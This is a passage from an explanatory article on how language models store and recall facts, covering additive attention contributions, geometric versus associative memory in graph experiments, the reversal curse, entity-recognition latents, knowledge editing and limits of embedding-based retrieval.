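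The maps may succeed where the early layers have made the answer prominent, since a country's name brings its capital to mind but few people's names bring their fathers to mind. Relations with few possible answers are an exception, as a map can choose between two genders even though people aren't generally known for their gender. Some successes are also less impressive than they look, because the tests check only the first token of an answer. When asked where someone studied, OLMo began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people.

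Rohweder and colleagues also separated the two parts of the map, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The complete map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22. It still gave 12 correct capitals when they replaced the part that depends on the country with the corresponding part of the map for largest cities, but the constant part alone gave none. In this test, the constant part seems to determine which relation the map computes, while the other part supplies information about the country.

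### Answers as sums of weak contributions

According to Geva and colleagues, the last position uses the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's state. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found a less selective process in Pythia-2.8B (*Summing Up The Facts*, 2023). An attention head's output is a sum over the words it attends to, so they could measure how much of each head's contribution to a token's score came from the subject and how much came from the relation.

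Some heads attended mainly to the subject and raised the scores of its attributes, whether or not they fitted the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one head still raised the score of "basketball". Other heads attended mainly to the relation and raised many possible answers, such as a whole range of countries, regardless of the subject. A further group of heads did both. The MLPs at the last position also raised possible answers to the relation. For the Space Needle, with invented scores, the sum might look like this:

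| Source of the score | Seattle | tower | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information from "Space Needle" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Information from "in the city of" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

With these three tokens as the whole vocabulary, each source alone gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.47, tied with a wrong answer, but together they give it 0.79. So the model can find the one token that fits both the subject and the relation without any single component combining them.

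Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts. Their preliminary results suggest that in larger models, the heads that attend to the relation depend more on the subject. The additive account also keeps part of the three-step account, because the heads that attend to the subject still take its attributes from a state that earlier layers have enriched.

In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe another route, in which an MLP looks up the fact at the end of the prompt instead of at the subject. In GPT-2 small, given a prompt like "The capital of France is", attention heads moved the country's name to the last position, and a late MLP then shifted the state towards the capital. "France" became prominent at layer 9, and "Paris" overtook it at layer 10. The researchers report similar mechanisms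 in models up to Llama-2 7B. GPT-2 small could also find some capitals another way, because one of the heads that moved the country's name could produce them directly.

### Two facts in one pass

Some questions require a model to retrieve one fact and use it to find another. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They found active directions for Texas, which the prompt does not mention. When they replaced these with directions for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used "Texas" as an intermediate step without writing it. The swap of "spider" for "ant" by Gurnee and colleagues is similar evidence from newer Claude models.

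A correct answer does not prove that a model took both steps. Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed Texas. Under the additive account, this shortcut could work if "Dallas" raises the scores of several places in Texas and "capital" raises the scores of many capitals, giving "Austin" the highest total.

The second step can also come too late. If the early layers hold most of the facts about Texas, a model that identifies the state only in a later layer can't return to those layers to retrieve them. In 2024, Biran and colleagues tested this explanation by copying hidden states from later layers into earlier ones. For many questions that the models had answered incorrectly, at least one such copy led to the right answer. The alternative paths in Llama and Qwen suggest that later layers can retrieve many facts too, which might be why the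 second step often succeeds anyway.

Balesni and colleagues trained models on pairs of invented facts that appeared in separate documents. The models learned the individual facts but did no better than chance when they had to combine two of them without writing the intermediate answer. They did much better when they could write it down. Once the intermediate answer is part of the text, it passes through all the layers, including the early ones that add a subject's attributes.

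## Is a fact stored as a table entry or as a position in space?

A network could store facts in either of two ways. In an associative memory, such as an MLP that works as a key-value memory, the weights link pairs of vectors, like a lookup table, and the vectors themselves can be arbitrary. In a geometric memory, related items have related positions, and the positions themselves contain the facts. The circle of months shows that a model's vectors can express how things are related.

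### One small graph stored both ways

Suppose a railway line has four stations, A, B, C and D, in that order. The facts to store are that A is next to B, B is next to C, and C is next to D. Mathematicians call this a graph, with the stations as its nodes and the links between neighbours as its edges.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, define both kinds of memory by how they score station v as an answer to "What is next to station u?" An associative memory uses

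score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v),

where Φ(u) is the vector for station u and W is a matrix of learned numbers. The simplest version gives each station its own dimension, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. W then has the rows (0, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 0), with a 1 for every pair of neighbours. In general, W is the sum of the tensor products Φ(u) ⊗ Φ(v) over all linked pairs. Random vectors also work if they are nearly perpendicular. Researchers still use this model of recall. For example, *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), a study of training methods, describes a memory with fixed vectors and a trainable matrix between them.

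The simplest geometric memory has no matrix in between:

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v).

We can give the stations vectors of length 1 in a plane, at angles of 0, 40, 80 and 120 degrees. The score is then the cosine of the angle between two stations:

| Pair | Stops apart | Associative score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| A and C | 2 | 0 | 0.17 |
| A and D | 3 | 0 | −0.50 |

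Both memories rank a station's neighbours above stations further away. The associative memory scores C and D equally as answers for A, but the geometric memory also places C closer to A than D is, even though none of the three stored facts links A to C or D. A disadvantage of the geometric scores is that each station scores highest with itself, so the network needs some way to suppress that answer.

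### A task that pure lookup should fail

Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from a central node, to find out which kind of memory a network forms. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on two kinds of example. In the first, which covers every edge in both directions, the model receives a node and has to name a neighbour. In the second, which covers only 75 percent of the paths, it receives the last node of a path and has to write out the whole path from the centre. They tested the model on the remaining paths, where it had seen every edge but never the whole path.

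The first step away from the centre is the difficult one. With 10,000 paths, a random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, but after the correct first step, the model only has to keep following edges outwards. In the strictest version of the task, the researchers trained the model on the first step alone. On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, it reached up to 100 percent accuracy on unseen paths. Mamba, a type of network that processes text without attention, also succeeded.

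A model with a pure lookup table would have to work backwards from the end of the path, looking up the node before the last one, then the node before that, for as many as ten steps. Training would give feedback only on the final answer. If nine lookups were right and one was wrong, the result would be an unrelated node, and the feedback would not show that the answer was close. The number of possible chains of lookups grows exponentially with their length, and training would have to find the right one almost by chance.

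The geometry lets the model choose the first step of a path with one comparison instead of following the whole chain. Suppose the central node has two neighbours, p at (1, 0.1) and q at (0.1, 1), and the path through p ends at a node with the vector (0.9, 0.2). The last node's dot product is 0.92 with p and 0.29 with q, so the model can choose p. In the trained transformer's embeddings, the last node of a path was likewise generally closer to the first node of the same path than to the first nodes of other paths.

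When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the token embeddings at their random starting values, the transformer failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the training data. With trainable embeddings, accuracy began to rise within a few thousand passes. They call this preliminary evidence because they have no proof that a chain of lookups is hard to learn in this setting. Most existing theorems show only that some function in a large class is hard to learn, and the chain of lookups may not be such a function.

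The same puzzle is much harder when the graph is in the prompt. In 2024, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave transformers a new path-star graph in each prompt, and the models predicted the first step no better than chance. Noroozizadeh and colleagues reproduced this failure on graphs with as few as two paths. Each prompt arranges the nodes differently, so no fixed set of embeddings can reflect every graph.

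The transformer's success with memorized graphs also has limits. It failed on the large graphs when the training examples gave each edge only in the outward direction. In a variant where the paths keep branching, its accuracy was much lower, though still above chance, on test paths from branches that appeared in no training path.

### Four explanations that do not work

The geometry appeared even when the researchers trained the network only on single edges, so it doesn't require examples that teach whole paths, which might force the network to arrange its nodes by path. After brief further training on the first step, a model trained this way reached high accuracy on unseen paths, though the accuracy soon dropped again.

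A lack of room for a lookup table does not explain why these small networks develop a geometry. The researchers trained them with one trainable layer between frozen embeddings, so they could store the edges only as a lookup table, and they memorized every edge. When the embeddings were trainable, the same networks developed a geometry.

The lookup table is also no harder to learn than the geometry. In wide networks on small graphs, training formed a complete table in two steps, while the geometry took about 100 to 200. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the two-step result required a high learning rate, at which the geometry did not form at all. In narrower networks, the table took hundreds of steps too.

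Finally, for graphs with about as many edges as nodes, neither a table nor a geometric arrangement is clearly more compact. Noroozizadeh and colleagues estimate that a table needs log₂(number of nodes) bits per edge, because each entry has to identify one node. For a ring of 15 nodes, this is about 59 bits, or 117 if the table stores both directions. Placing the nodes in a plane takes about 87 bits by their formula. In ordinary language, however, regularities can make a geometric arrangement much shorter than a list.

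### The spectral account

To study how the geometry forms, Noroozizadeh and colleagues turned to a simpler network that consists only of an embedding table, which it also uses as its output table. The design resembles Node2Vec, an established method for turning graphs into vectors. Without a matrix in the middle, the network can't store an ordinary lookup table. Each training step changes the embeddings V, which have one row per node, by

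ΔV = η C V, where C = (T − P) + (T − P)ᵀ.

Here η is the learning rate, T contains the probability of each next node in the training data, and P contains the network's predicted probabilities. Each node's vector moves towards the vectors of nodes that the network predicts too rarely and away from those it predicts too often.

On the railway line, A always leads to B, while B leads to A or C with probability 0.5 each. If the embeddings start close to zero, the network at first gives every station a probability of 0.25. We can then calculate the eigenvectors of the matrix C, which are patterns across the four stations that the matrix only multiplies by a number. The pattern (0.57, 0.41, −0.41, −0.57) puts the stations in their order along the line, and the matrix multiplies it by 1.08. The matrix multiplies one other pattern by 0.21 and the last two by negative numbers.

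With η = 0.1, each step therefore enlarges the ordered pattern by 10.8 percent and the second pattern by 2.1 percent. If the predictions barely change over 50 steps, the ordered pattern grows to about 170 times its original size and the second to less than three times, while the last two shrink. Stations A and D end up at opposite ends of the space even though they never appear together in the training data.

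This is a "spectral" account because mathematicians call the set of a matrix's eigenvalues its spectrum. The strongest patterns carry information about distant nodes because they dominate after many steps along the edges. An eigenvector with eigenvalue 3 is three times as strong as one with eigenvalue 1 after one step, but 81 times as strong after four.

As training continues, the predictions improve and C changes. In the researchers' small graphs, the weaker patterns faded from V until only a few strong ones remained, while C came to have no effect on those. The product CV therefore approached zero, and the embeddings stopped changing. The vectors for a ring used only two dimensions, although each had 100 coordinates, far more than the ring had nodes. These simple patterns emerged without a shortage of dimensions, a penalty on large weights or training on nodes several steps apart, which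 are the causes many earlier theories propose. The researchers have only a partial proof of why the embeddings settle as they do.

Deeper networks sometimes learned a zigzag instead, placing neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. A possible explanation is that an alternating pattern lowers the high score each node has with itself, and the layers between the embeddings and the output allow a deeper network to use such a pattern. The zigzag usually disappeared when the training data also included examples in which a node follows itself.

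### What remains unexplained

The simple network can't store facts in a lookup table, so the spectral account doesn't explain why a deeper network that can do so still forms a geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave this question open. They suspect that transformers combine both kinds of memory, because the transformer's geometry was less regular than the simple network's.

Whether a network stores facts as a geometry or as a lookup table depends partly on training settings that have nothing to do with the facts. On a small ring, networks whose embeddings started with a standard deviation of 0.02 learned a geometry even without a penalty on large weights. When the standard deviation was 1 and the learning rate was low, a network stored a pure lookup table. Raising the learning rate or adding the penalty made the solution more geometric.

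There is little independent replication so far. *Geometric Memory*, an individual's unreviewed reproduction report, had mixed results. Accuracy was about 60 percent on a graph with 1,111 nodes, compared with about 100 percent in the original study, according to the report. A run with 1,000 paths learned its training examples perfectly but still scored 0 percent on the test when the report's author stopped it after 1,231 of 10,000 planned passes, which may have been too few. Like the original study, the report found geometric structure with trainable embeddings and none with frozen ones, but it found no match between the transformer's embeddings and the graph's eigenvectors.

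A network may also be able to reason without using its geometry. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) studied networks that infer the order of items from comparisons. One intervention shifted the networks' direct answers towards an unrelated order, but after eight reasoning steps, the answers agreed with that order only at about chance level. This fits the paper's hypothesis that the networks use ranks stored in their geometry where possible, but can also work out an order largely without them.

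### A subject as the sum of its attributes

The path-star graph has only one kind of link, but a person has a birthplace, an occupation, a native language and many other attributes. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) asked how a network could store several relations geometrically. In their account, a subject's embedding is a sum of vectors, one for each attribute, and the MLP selects the attribute needed to answer the question.

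They prove that a one-layer transformer can work this way by constructing one. A small example with two relations, "born in" and "died in", shows how it works. Let the code for Ulm be (1, −1) and the code for Princeton (1, 1). Einstein was born in Ulm and died in Princeton, so his embedding consists of both codes in order, (1, −1, 1, 1). Attention brings together this embedding and the number j of the relation in the question. If block i of the embedding is vᵢ, the MLP computes

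sum over all i of [ReLU(vᵢ − 2|i − j|) − ReLU(−vᵢ − 2|i − j|)].

For "died in", j is 2. The formula subtracts nothing in block 2, and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so the result is (1, 1). In block 1, it subtracts 2 from coordinates that are only 1 or −1, so both ReLU terms are zero. Adding the two blocks' results gives (1, 1), the code for Princeton. This MLP contains no information about Einstein and would work equally well for anyone else.

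With N subjects and R relations, the construction needs 6R log₂ N + 1 dimensions, so doubling the number of subjects adds only 6R dimensions. By contrast, Nichani and colleagues had analysed transformers with fixed random embeddings, where the number of attention or MLP parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts, N × R.

### Do trained networks find this solution?

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. Each relation assigned the subjects random answers from a shared set, so the networks had no patterns to learn. With 16 relations, the networks memorized every fact with 128 dimensions when the embeddings were trainable, but needed 512 when the embeddings were frozen. The construction would need 1,153 dimensions, so the trained networks used a much more compact version of it.

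The researchers then varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, with eight relations. With trainable embeddings, the number of dimensions needed grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects, as the theory predicts. With frozen embeddings, the dimensions needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects if the MLP's size stayed fixed, and roughly in proportion to the square root of that number if the MLP grew with the embeddings.

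They also tested whether the networks use the predicted mechanism:

- For each relation, they fitted a linear map from a subject's embedding to its attribute. In trainable embeddings with enough dimensions, the maps worked almost perfectly on subjects they had not seen. In frozen ones they were at chance.
- They changed a subject's representation so that the map for one relation gave a different attribute. The network's answer for that relation changed accordingly, and its answers for other relations mostly stayed the same.
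- They invented a new set of random facts, froze the MLP and used the linear maps to calculate subject embeddings that contained the new answers. The network answered many questions about these facts correctly without any further training.

The transfer to new facts is the strongest evidence that the MLP acts as a selector. An MLP that had memorized the original facts would have performed at chance on the new ones. When the researchers repeated the test with networks trained on frozen embeddings, accuracy was close to chance. But the linear maps also contribute to the transfer, because they determine the format in which the new embeddings must store information.

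### Errors when space runs short

If the embeddings have too few dimensions, the attributes of a subject share them and interfere with one another. The theory predicts two kinds of error. In a gating failure, the network gives another attribute of the same subject, such as Einstein's birthplace instead of his place of death. In crowding, it gives the answer for a subject with a similar vector, or an answer whose vector is close to the right one.

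Ravfogel and colleagues classified the errors of networks that were too small for 16 relations. With 24, 32 and 48 dimensions, between 84 and 89 percent of errors were of the predicted kinds, most of them gating failures. The table compares networks with similar accuracy:

| Embeddings | Dimensions | Accuracy | Errors that were gating failures | Median rank of the right answer when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
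| Trainable | 24 | 6% | 78% | 36 |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 124 |
| Trainable | 48 | 59% | 84% | 3 |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 7 |

Only 0.37 percent of random wrong answers would be gating failures. The frozen networks also confuse a subject's attributes far more often than that, so a single error of this kind does not reveal which memory a network has. The two kinds of memory differ in how often they produce such errors at the same accuracy. The researchers think these errors resemble a language model confusing one capital with another, but they have not tested whether the cause is the same.

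### Why writing down the steps helps

To answer a question such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", a network has to follow two relations. If it can't write anything before the answer, it could use an MLP as a table of all facts and look up one step per layer. The MLP's width would then grow in proportion to N × R, the number of subjects times the number of relations. Alternatively, the network could store the answers to every chain of relations in each subject's embedding. With 16 relations, there are 256 chains of two steps and 65,536 chains of four.

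Ravfogel and colleagues prove by a counting argument that every transformer that answers in one go faces this trade-off between large embeddings and large weights. They then show that a one-layer transformer can avoid it by writing down each intermediate answer, a method known as chain of thought. For k steps, it needs a number of dimensions proportional to R log N + k. Once the network has written the name of x's wife, the program fetches her embedding, which encodes who her mother is. The network therefore answers a series of single-step questions and never has to store whole chains.

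In experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, networks with trainable embeddings and written steps answered almost perfectly, even with 16 relations and four steps. Without written steps, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps and relations grew. Networks with frozen embeddings failed nearly every time, with or without written steps. All these networks had a single layer, whereas the constructions that answer without writing use one layer per step, so a deeper network might have done better. The training data for written steps also included every intermediate answer.

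The transformers on the path-star graph could follow up to ten links without writing out intermediate steps because every node there has only one route back to the centre. A node's embedding therefore only has to identify its path. With random relations, every chain has a separate answer, and no single position can summarize them all.

### Probes of pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for similar structure in real language models by training linear probes on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4. Each probe took the hidden state at the end of a subject's name and predicted the output vector for the first token of an attribute. The subjects were people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, and the probes were tested on names left out of their training data.

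They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score of 1 when the right token ranks first in the whole vocabulary, ½ when it ranks second, and so on. At the best layer, the average over the five models was 0.69 for people and 0.44 for films. For people, it was already 0.44 at the embeddings. Some of that score may come from the names themselves, since a person's name can suggest a language or country.

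The facts in this test came from Claude, so the researchers repeated it on T-REx, a collection that matches Wikipedia text to entries in the Wikidata database. They tested only the two Llama models and Qwen3 14B, each only on facts it knew. The probes ranked the right token first in 53 to 55 percent of cases, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always choosing the most common answer.

These results are correlations, because the researchers did not test whether the pretrained models use this information the way their small networks do. The hidden states also did not match the theory's simplest version, in which the embedding table contains everything. The best results usually came from the second half of the layers. This fits the account of recall in which early layers add attributes to the subject's state.

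### How different are the two kinds of storage?

Associative and geometric memories both begin with a table lookup, in which the program fetches the row for the token "Einstein" by its exact number in the vocabulary. In an associative memory, that row is an arbitrary key that is useful only together with the weights, while in a geometric memory it already contains the facts or reflects how the items are related.

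The facts do not take up much less space either. With 4,096 subjects and 128 dimensions, the embedding table holds 524,288 numbers for 65,536 facts, or eight numbers per fact. Random facts can't be compressed, so facts moved out of the MLP still need space elsewhere. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of parameters is similar. The advantage is speed, because fetching one row takes much less computation than passing a state through a large MLP.

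A pretrained model could also combine the two. An early MLP could store a name's attributes as table entries, look them up, and add them to the state, where they would become part of its position in space. Later layers could then select from this sum, as Ravfogel and colleagues' MLP does.

Both studies used artificial facts to isolate the mechanisms. Real facts have regularities that random ones lack. For example, people born in Japan usually speak Japanese, so a model doesn't have to store the two attributes separately. Such regularities should favour a geometric arrangement, but nobody has measured how much of a large model's knowledge takes that form. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is unclear how to even define the boundary between the two kinds of memory in a network with many layers.

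## How does this differ from retrieving a fact from a symbolic database?

Suppose we ask three systems "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" The first is a knowledge graph, which holds three-part records such as "Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer". The second is a vector database, which holds passages of text, each with a vector. The third is a language model that has to answer from its weights.

To query the knowledge graph, someone must first write the question as the pattern "Tom Cruise, mother, ?". The program finds every record whose first two parts match and returns the third part of each. If no record matches, it returns an empty result.

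The vector database uses an embedding model (a network trained to give related texts similar vectors) to turn the question into a vector, say (0.8, 0.6). A passage about Cruise's family has the vector (0.6, 0.8), one about his films has (1, 0), and one about tides has (0, −1). Their cosines with the question's vector are 0.96, 0.8 and −0.6, so the database returns the family passage, and the user still has to find the name in it. If we delete the family passage, the database returns the one about films, which is now the nearest.

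In the language model, the state at "Cruise" collects attributes of the actor, attention extracts what fits the question, and the unembedding scores every token. The model writes "Mary" and runs again for each remaining token of the name. No step checks whether a record exists. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a model that never learned the name still writes something, either a plausible name or "I don't know".

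| | Knowledge graph | Vector database | Language model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Exact match with the key | Nearest vectors | Dot products with many learned vectors at once |
| Exactness | Returns the record unchanged | Returns a passage unchanged, but perhaps the wrong one | Rebuilds the answer token by token |
| Missing entries | Empty result | Nearest passage anyway, unless there is a minimum similarity | Some answer, unless the model has learned to decline |
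| Updating | Change one record | Replace the passage and its vector | Change the weights, with uncertain effects on related facts |
| Deletion | Remove the record | Remove the passage and its vector | No single place to remove the fact from |
| Source | Can be part of the record | The passage itself | Not attached to the fact |
| Composition | Follows links one by one | Needs several searches | Sometimes works in one pass, better with written steps |
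| Generalization | Only what explicit rules derive | Finds passages with different wording | Handles new wordings and can infer unstated facts, rightly or wrongly |

### Facts learned in one direction

A program can also use the record for Tom Cruise's mother to find her son, by matching the record's last two parts and returning the first. Language models are much less reliable at this kind of reversal. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79 percent of the time. When they asked for the child of each parent it had named, it named the child only 33 percent of the time.

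GPT-4's training text probably mentions celebrities and their parents more often in one order than the other, so the researchers also ran a controlled test. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote each fact in 30 ways, always keeping the name and description in the same order.

| Order in training | Correct when the question has the same order | Correct when the order is reversed |
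|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on sentences of the form "A is B", where A is a name and B is a description, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one when the question started from the description. Larger models, more data, and extra examples of other facts in both orders did not help. But when "A is B" was in the prompt, models could easily answer questions that started from B. Models can therefore make the inference, but training on the sentence doesn't store the reversed fact.

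An associative memory would fail in the same way. Let A be (1, 0) and B be (0, 1). Storing "A leads to B" gives a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the score for B given A is 1 and for A given B is 0. A geometric memory that scores pairs by a plain dot product would succeed in both directions, since a · b equals b · a for any vectors a and b. In this respect, fine-tuned facts behave more like table entries. However, real models use different vectors for input and output, so even a geometric memory need not be symmetric.

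Swapping A and B is not always valid. "A sparrow is a bird" does not imply that a bird is a sparrow. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines a reversal by an inverse relation, such as "child of" for "parent of". In a knowledge graph, too, the query "Mary Lee Pfeiffer, child, ?" returns nothing unless someone has specified that the two relations are inverses.

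### Fixing the behaviour without unifying the fact

As an early remedy, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within each name in their normal order. These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation.

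Another remedy is to hide words and train the model to restore them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* on BERT-Large, an older model that can attend to words on both sides, and on Gemma 3 4B, which can attend only to earlier words. They trained Gemma on a copy of each sentence with a gap in it, followed by the complete sentence. On facts about invented celebrities that the models had seen in only one order, BERT answered 86.4 percent of reversed questions correctly and Gemma 45.0 percent. With ordinary next-token training, almost no reversed questions were answered correctly.

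Accuracy fell to zero when training never hid the first name, A, in a fact linking A to B. The models learned to answer from B only if training had required them to predict A from B.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the MLP states from which the models predicted B given A with those from which they predicted A given B. The two states for the same fact were far apart. For Gemma, a linear probe could not distinguish the step between them from the step to an unrelated fact. The researchers conclude that the models store each fact as two separate entries. Some distance is unavoidable because the two states have to produce different words, and a non-linear connection could still exist. But if both predictions used a shared representation, their states would probably be closer together than those of unrelated facts.

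### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

The reversal problem is smaller in recent large models but has not disappeared. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the original text that led up to it. They then asked the model about the fact directly and in reverse, without that text.

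GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without written reasoning, however, they failed to reliably recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts. Among encoded facts, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent when asked directly and 74 percent when the question was reversed. Reasoning before answering reduced this gap from nine percentage points to two.

Popularity mattered even more. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5 percent of those from popular ones, but it recalled only 63.3 percent of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6 percent of the popular ones. In a database, a rarely read record is as easy to fetch as any other. The wording of the question made no significant difference in 104 statistical comparisons, so a model does not simply match the wording of its training text.

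In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that models have learned the association in both directions and only have difficulty recalling it. Another possible explanation is that the model checks each option in the direction it learned. If the question is which of four bands played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, the model can start from each band and check whether it leads to the club. Written reasoning could help in the same way, by producing candidates to check.

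*Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two other ways reasoning helps with simple facts. The extra tokens, whatever they contain, give the model more computation before it answers, and stating related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts the models had encoded but did not recall directly, and at most 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded.

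### How a model marks a name as known or unknown

A knowledge graph returns nothing for a name it does not contain, which shows that the name is missing. Some language models have internal signals that partly serve this purpose. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for these signals in Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model gave at least two correct attributes and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

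At the last token of the name, one latent was active mostly for known names and another mostly for unknown ones, across all four categories. For example, "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated the first, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated the second. The latents that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. They also showed the expected pattern for the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

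The researchers then changed these signals in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost every question about unknown names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" direction for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, the model invented an answer. Later attention heads normally extract a name's attributes by attending to the name, and strengthening the "unknown" direction reduced that attention. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so the experiment does not show how strongly the signals act in normal use.

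A misfire can also occur without intervention. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default to answer questions about people, and that directions for familiar names suppress this response. When they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model could not recall one of his papers. A database query specifies both a name and a relation, so it can return nothing for Karpathy's papers even if the database contains his name, whereas a signal that responds only to the name cannot indicate whether the model can recall his papers.

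### Changing and deleting facts

If a knowledge graph derives siblings from records of parents, correcting a parent also corrects the siblings. If the graph stores siblings as separate records, someone has to correct those records too. A database therefore does not guarantee consistent updates, but its designer can see which facts depend on which.

Nobody has such a list for a language model. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits spread to the facts they imply. For example, an edit that changes a person's parent should also change their siblings. The editing methods of the time often changed the target fact but not its consequences. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the methods that changed the weights.

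The way models recall facts suggests why an edit may not carry over to related questions. An edit can override the answer to one question while other questions still retrieve the original attribute, and most of the facts that Hochman and colleagues studied had a second path through the layers. If a model stores "A is B" separately from "B is A", changing one should leave the other unchanged.

Deleting a fact from a model is difficult in the same way. Deleting a database record removes it from the results of every query, unless there are other copies. Blocking one path to a fact in a model may stop the usual question from retrieving it, but a different question or another path may still retrieve it.

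### Approximate retrieval, interpolation and representation

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes what language models do as "approximate retrieval". He argues that a database returns exactly what it stores, while a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word and is not guaranteed to reproduce even an answer it has memorized. He also uses the term to argue that people mistake retrieval for reasoning. His description fits the dependence on popularity and direction. It explains less about how a model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, because that answer depended on an unstated intermediate step. This could be called two retrievals in a row, but an explanation of the answer would still have to include that step and how the model uses it.

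François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning tests, compares a language model to a database of programs. He says a prompt such as "rewrite this poem in the style of Shakespeare" both selects a program and supplies its input. A query can also retrieve something between the stored programs, so he calls the database interpolative. This view fits the linear maps for relations, which work for many subjects. It also fits the MLPs in Ravfogel and colleagues' small networks, which could select attributes from new embeddings. But not every point in between is useful, as the straight paths between days of the week showed.

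In arguing against pure look-up, Yetman gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to count as a representation of some feature:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can use that information.
- Using it makes robust behaviour related to the feature possible.
- The state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

Information here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature. "Robust" means that small changes in the circumstances do not disrupt the behaviour, whether or not it succeeds. Someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but is still using a map. A false answer is therefore not evidence that a model lacks representations.

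Claude's character count is a good candidate for a representation, because the model relies on it to break lines at many different widths. A database entry can also carry information and cause an answer, but a lookup by exact key fails if one letter of the key changes. Kambhampati and Yetman could both be right about factual recall, because a model can rebuild an answer inexactly from internal states that represent parts of the answer. Yetman leaves open whether such states amount to concepts, beliefs or understanding.

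### Adding retrieved text to the prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation combines a language model with an external collection of documents. For a question about Tom Cruise's mother, a program searches the collection, often with a vector database, and puts the best-matching passages into the prompt. The model then writes an answer based on them. Updating a fact means replacing a document, and the user can check the passage the answer came from.

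This avoids some of the problems of recall from weights. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on "A is B" may fail to name A when asked about B, but can usually do so when the sentence is in its prompt. But the prompt can also override stored knowledge, as it did when GPT-J's prompt said that the capital of England is Oslo. So if the search returns a false or outdated passage, the model may repeat it even if it learned the correct fact in training.

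### What search with single vectors cannot return

The search step also can't return some combinations of documents if the vectors have too few dimensions. Suppose four documents have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A query (a, b) gives them scores of a, b, −a and −b. No query can return the first and third documents as the clear top two, because when one scores above zero, the other scores below zero and at least one of the remaining documents scores higher. In three dimensions, if the four documents are at the corners of a tetrahedron, a query can return any pair as the top two.

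Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general bound. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents out of n, some query ranks that set at the top, with a gap of at least 2γ between the lowest score inside the set and the highest outside it. If all vectors have length 1, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

d ≥ log(number of possible sets) / log(1 + 1/γ).

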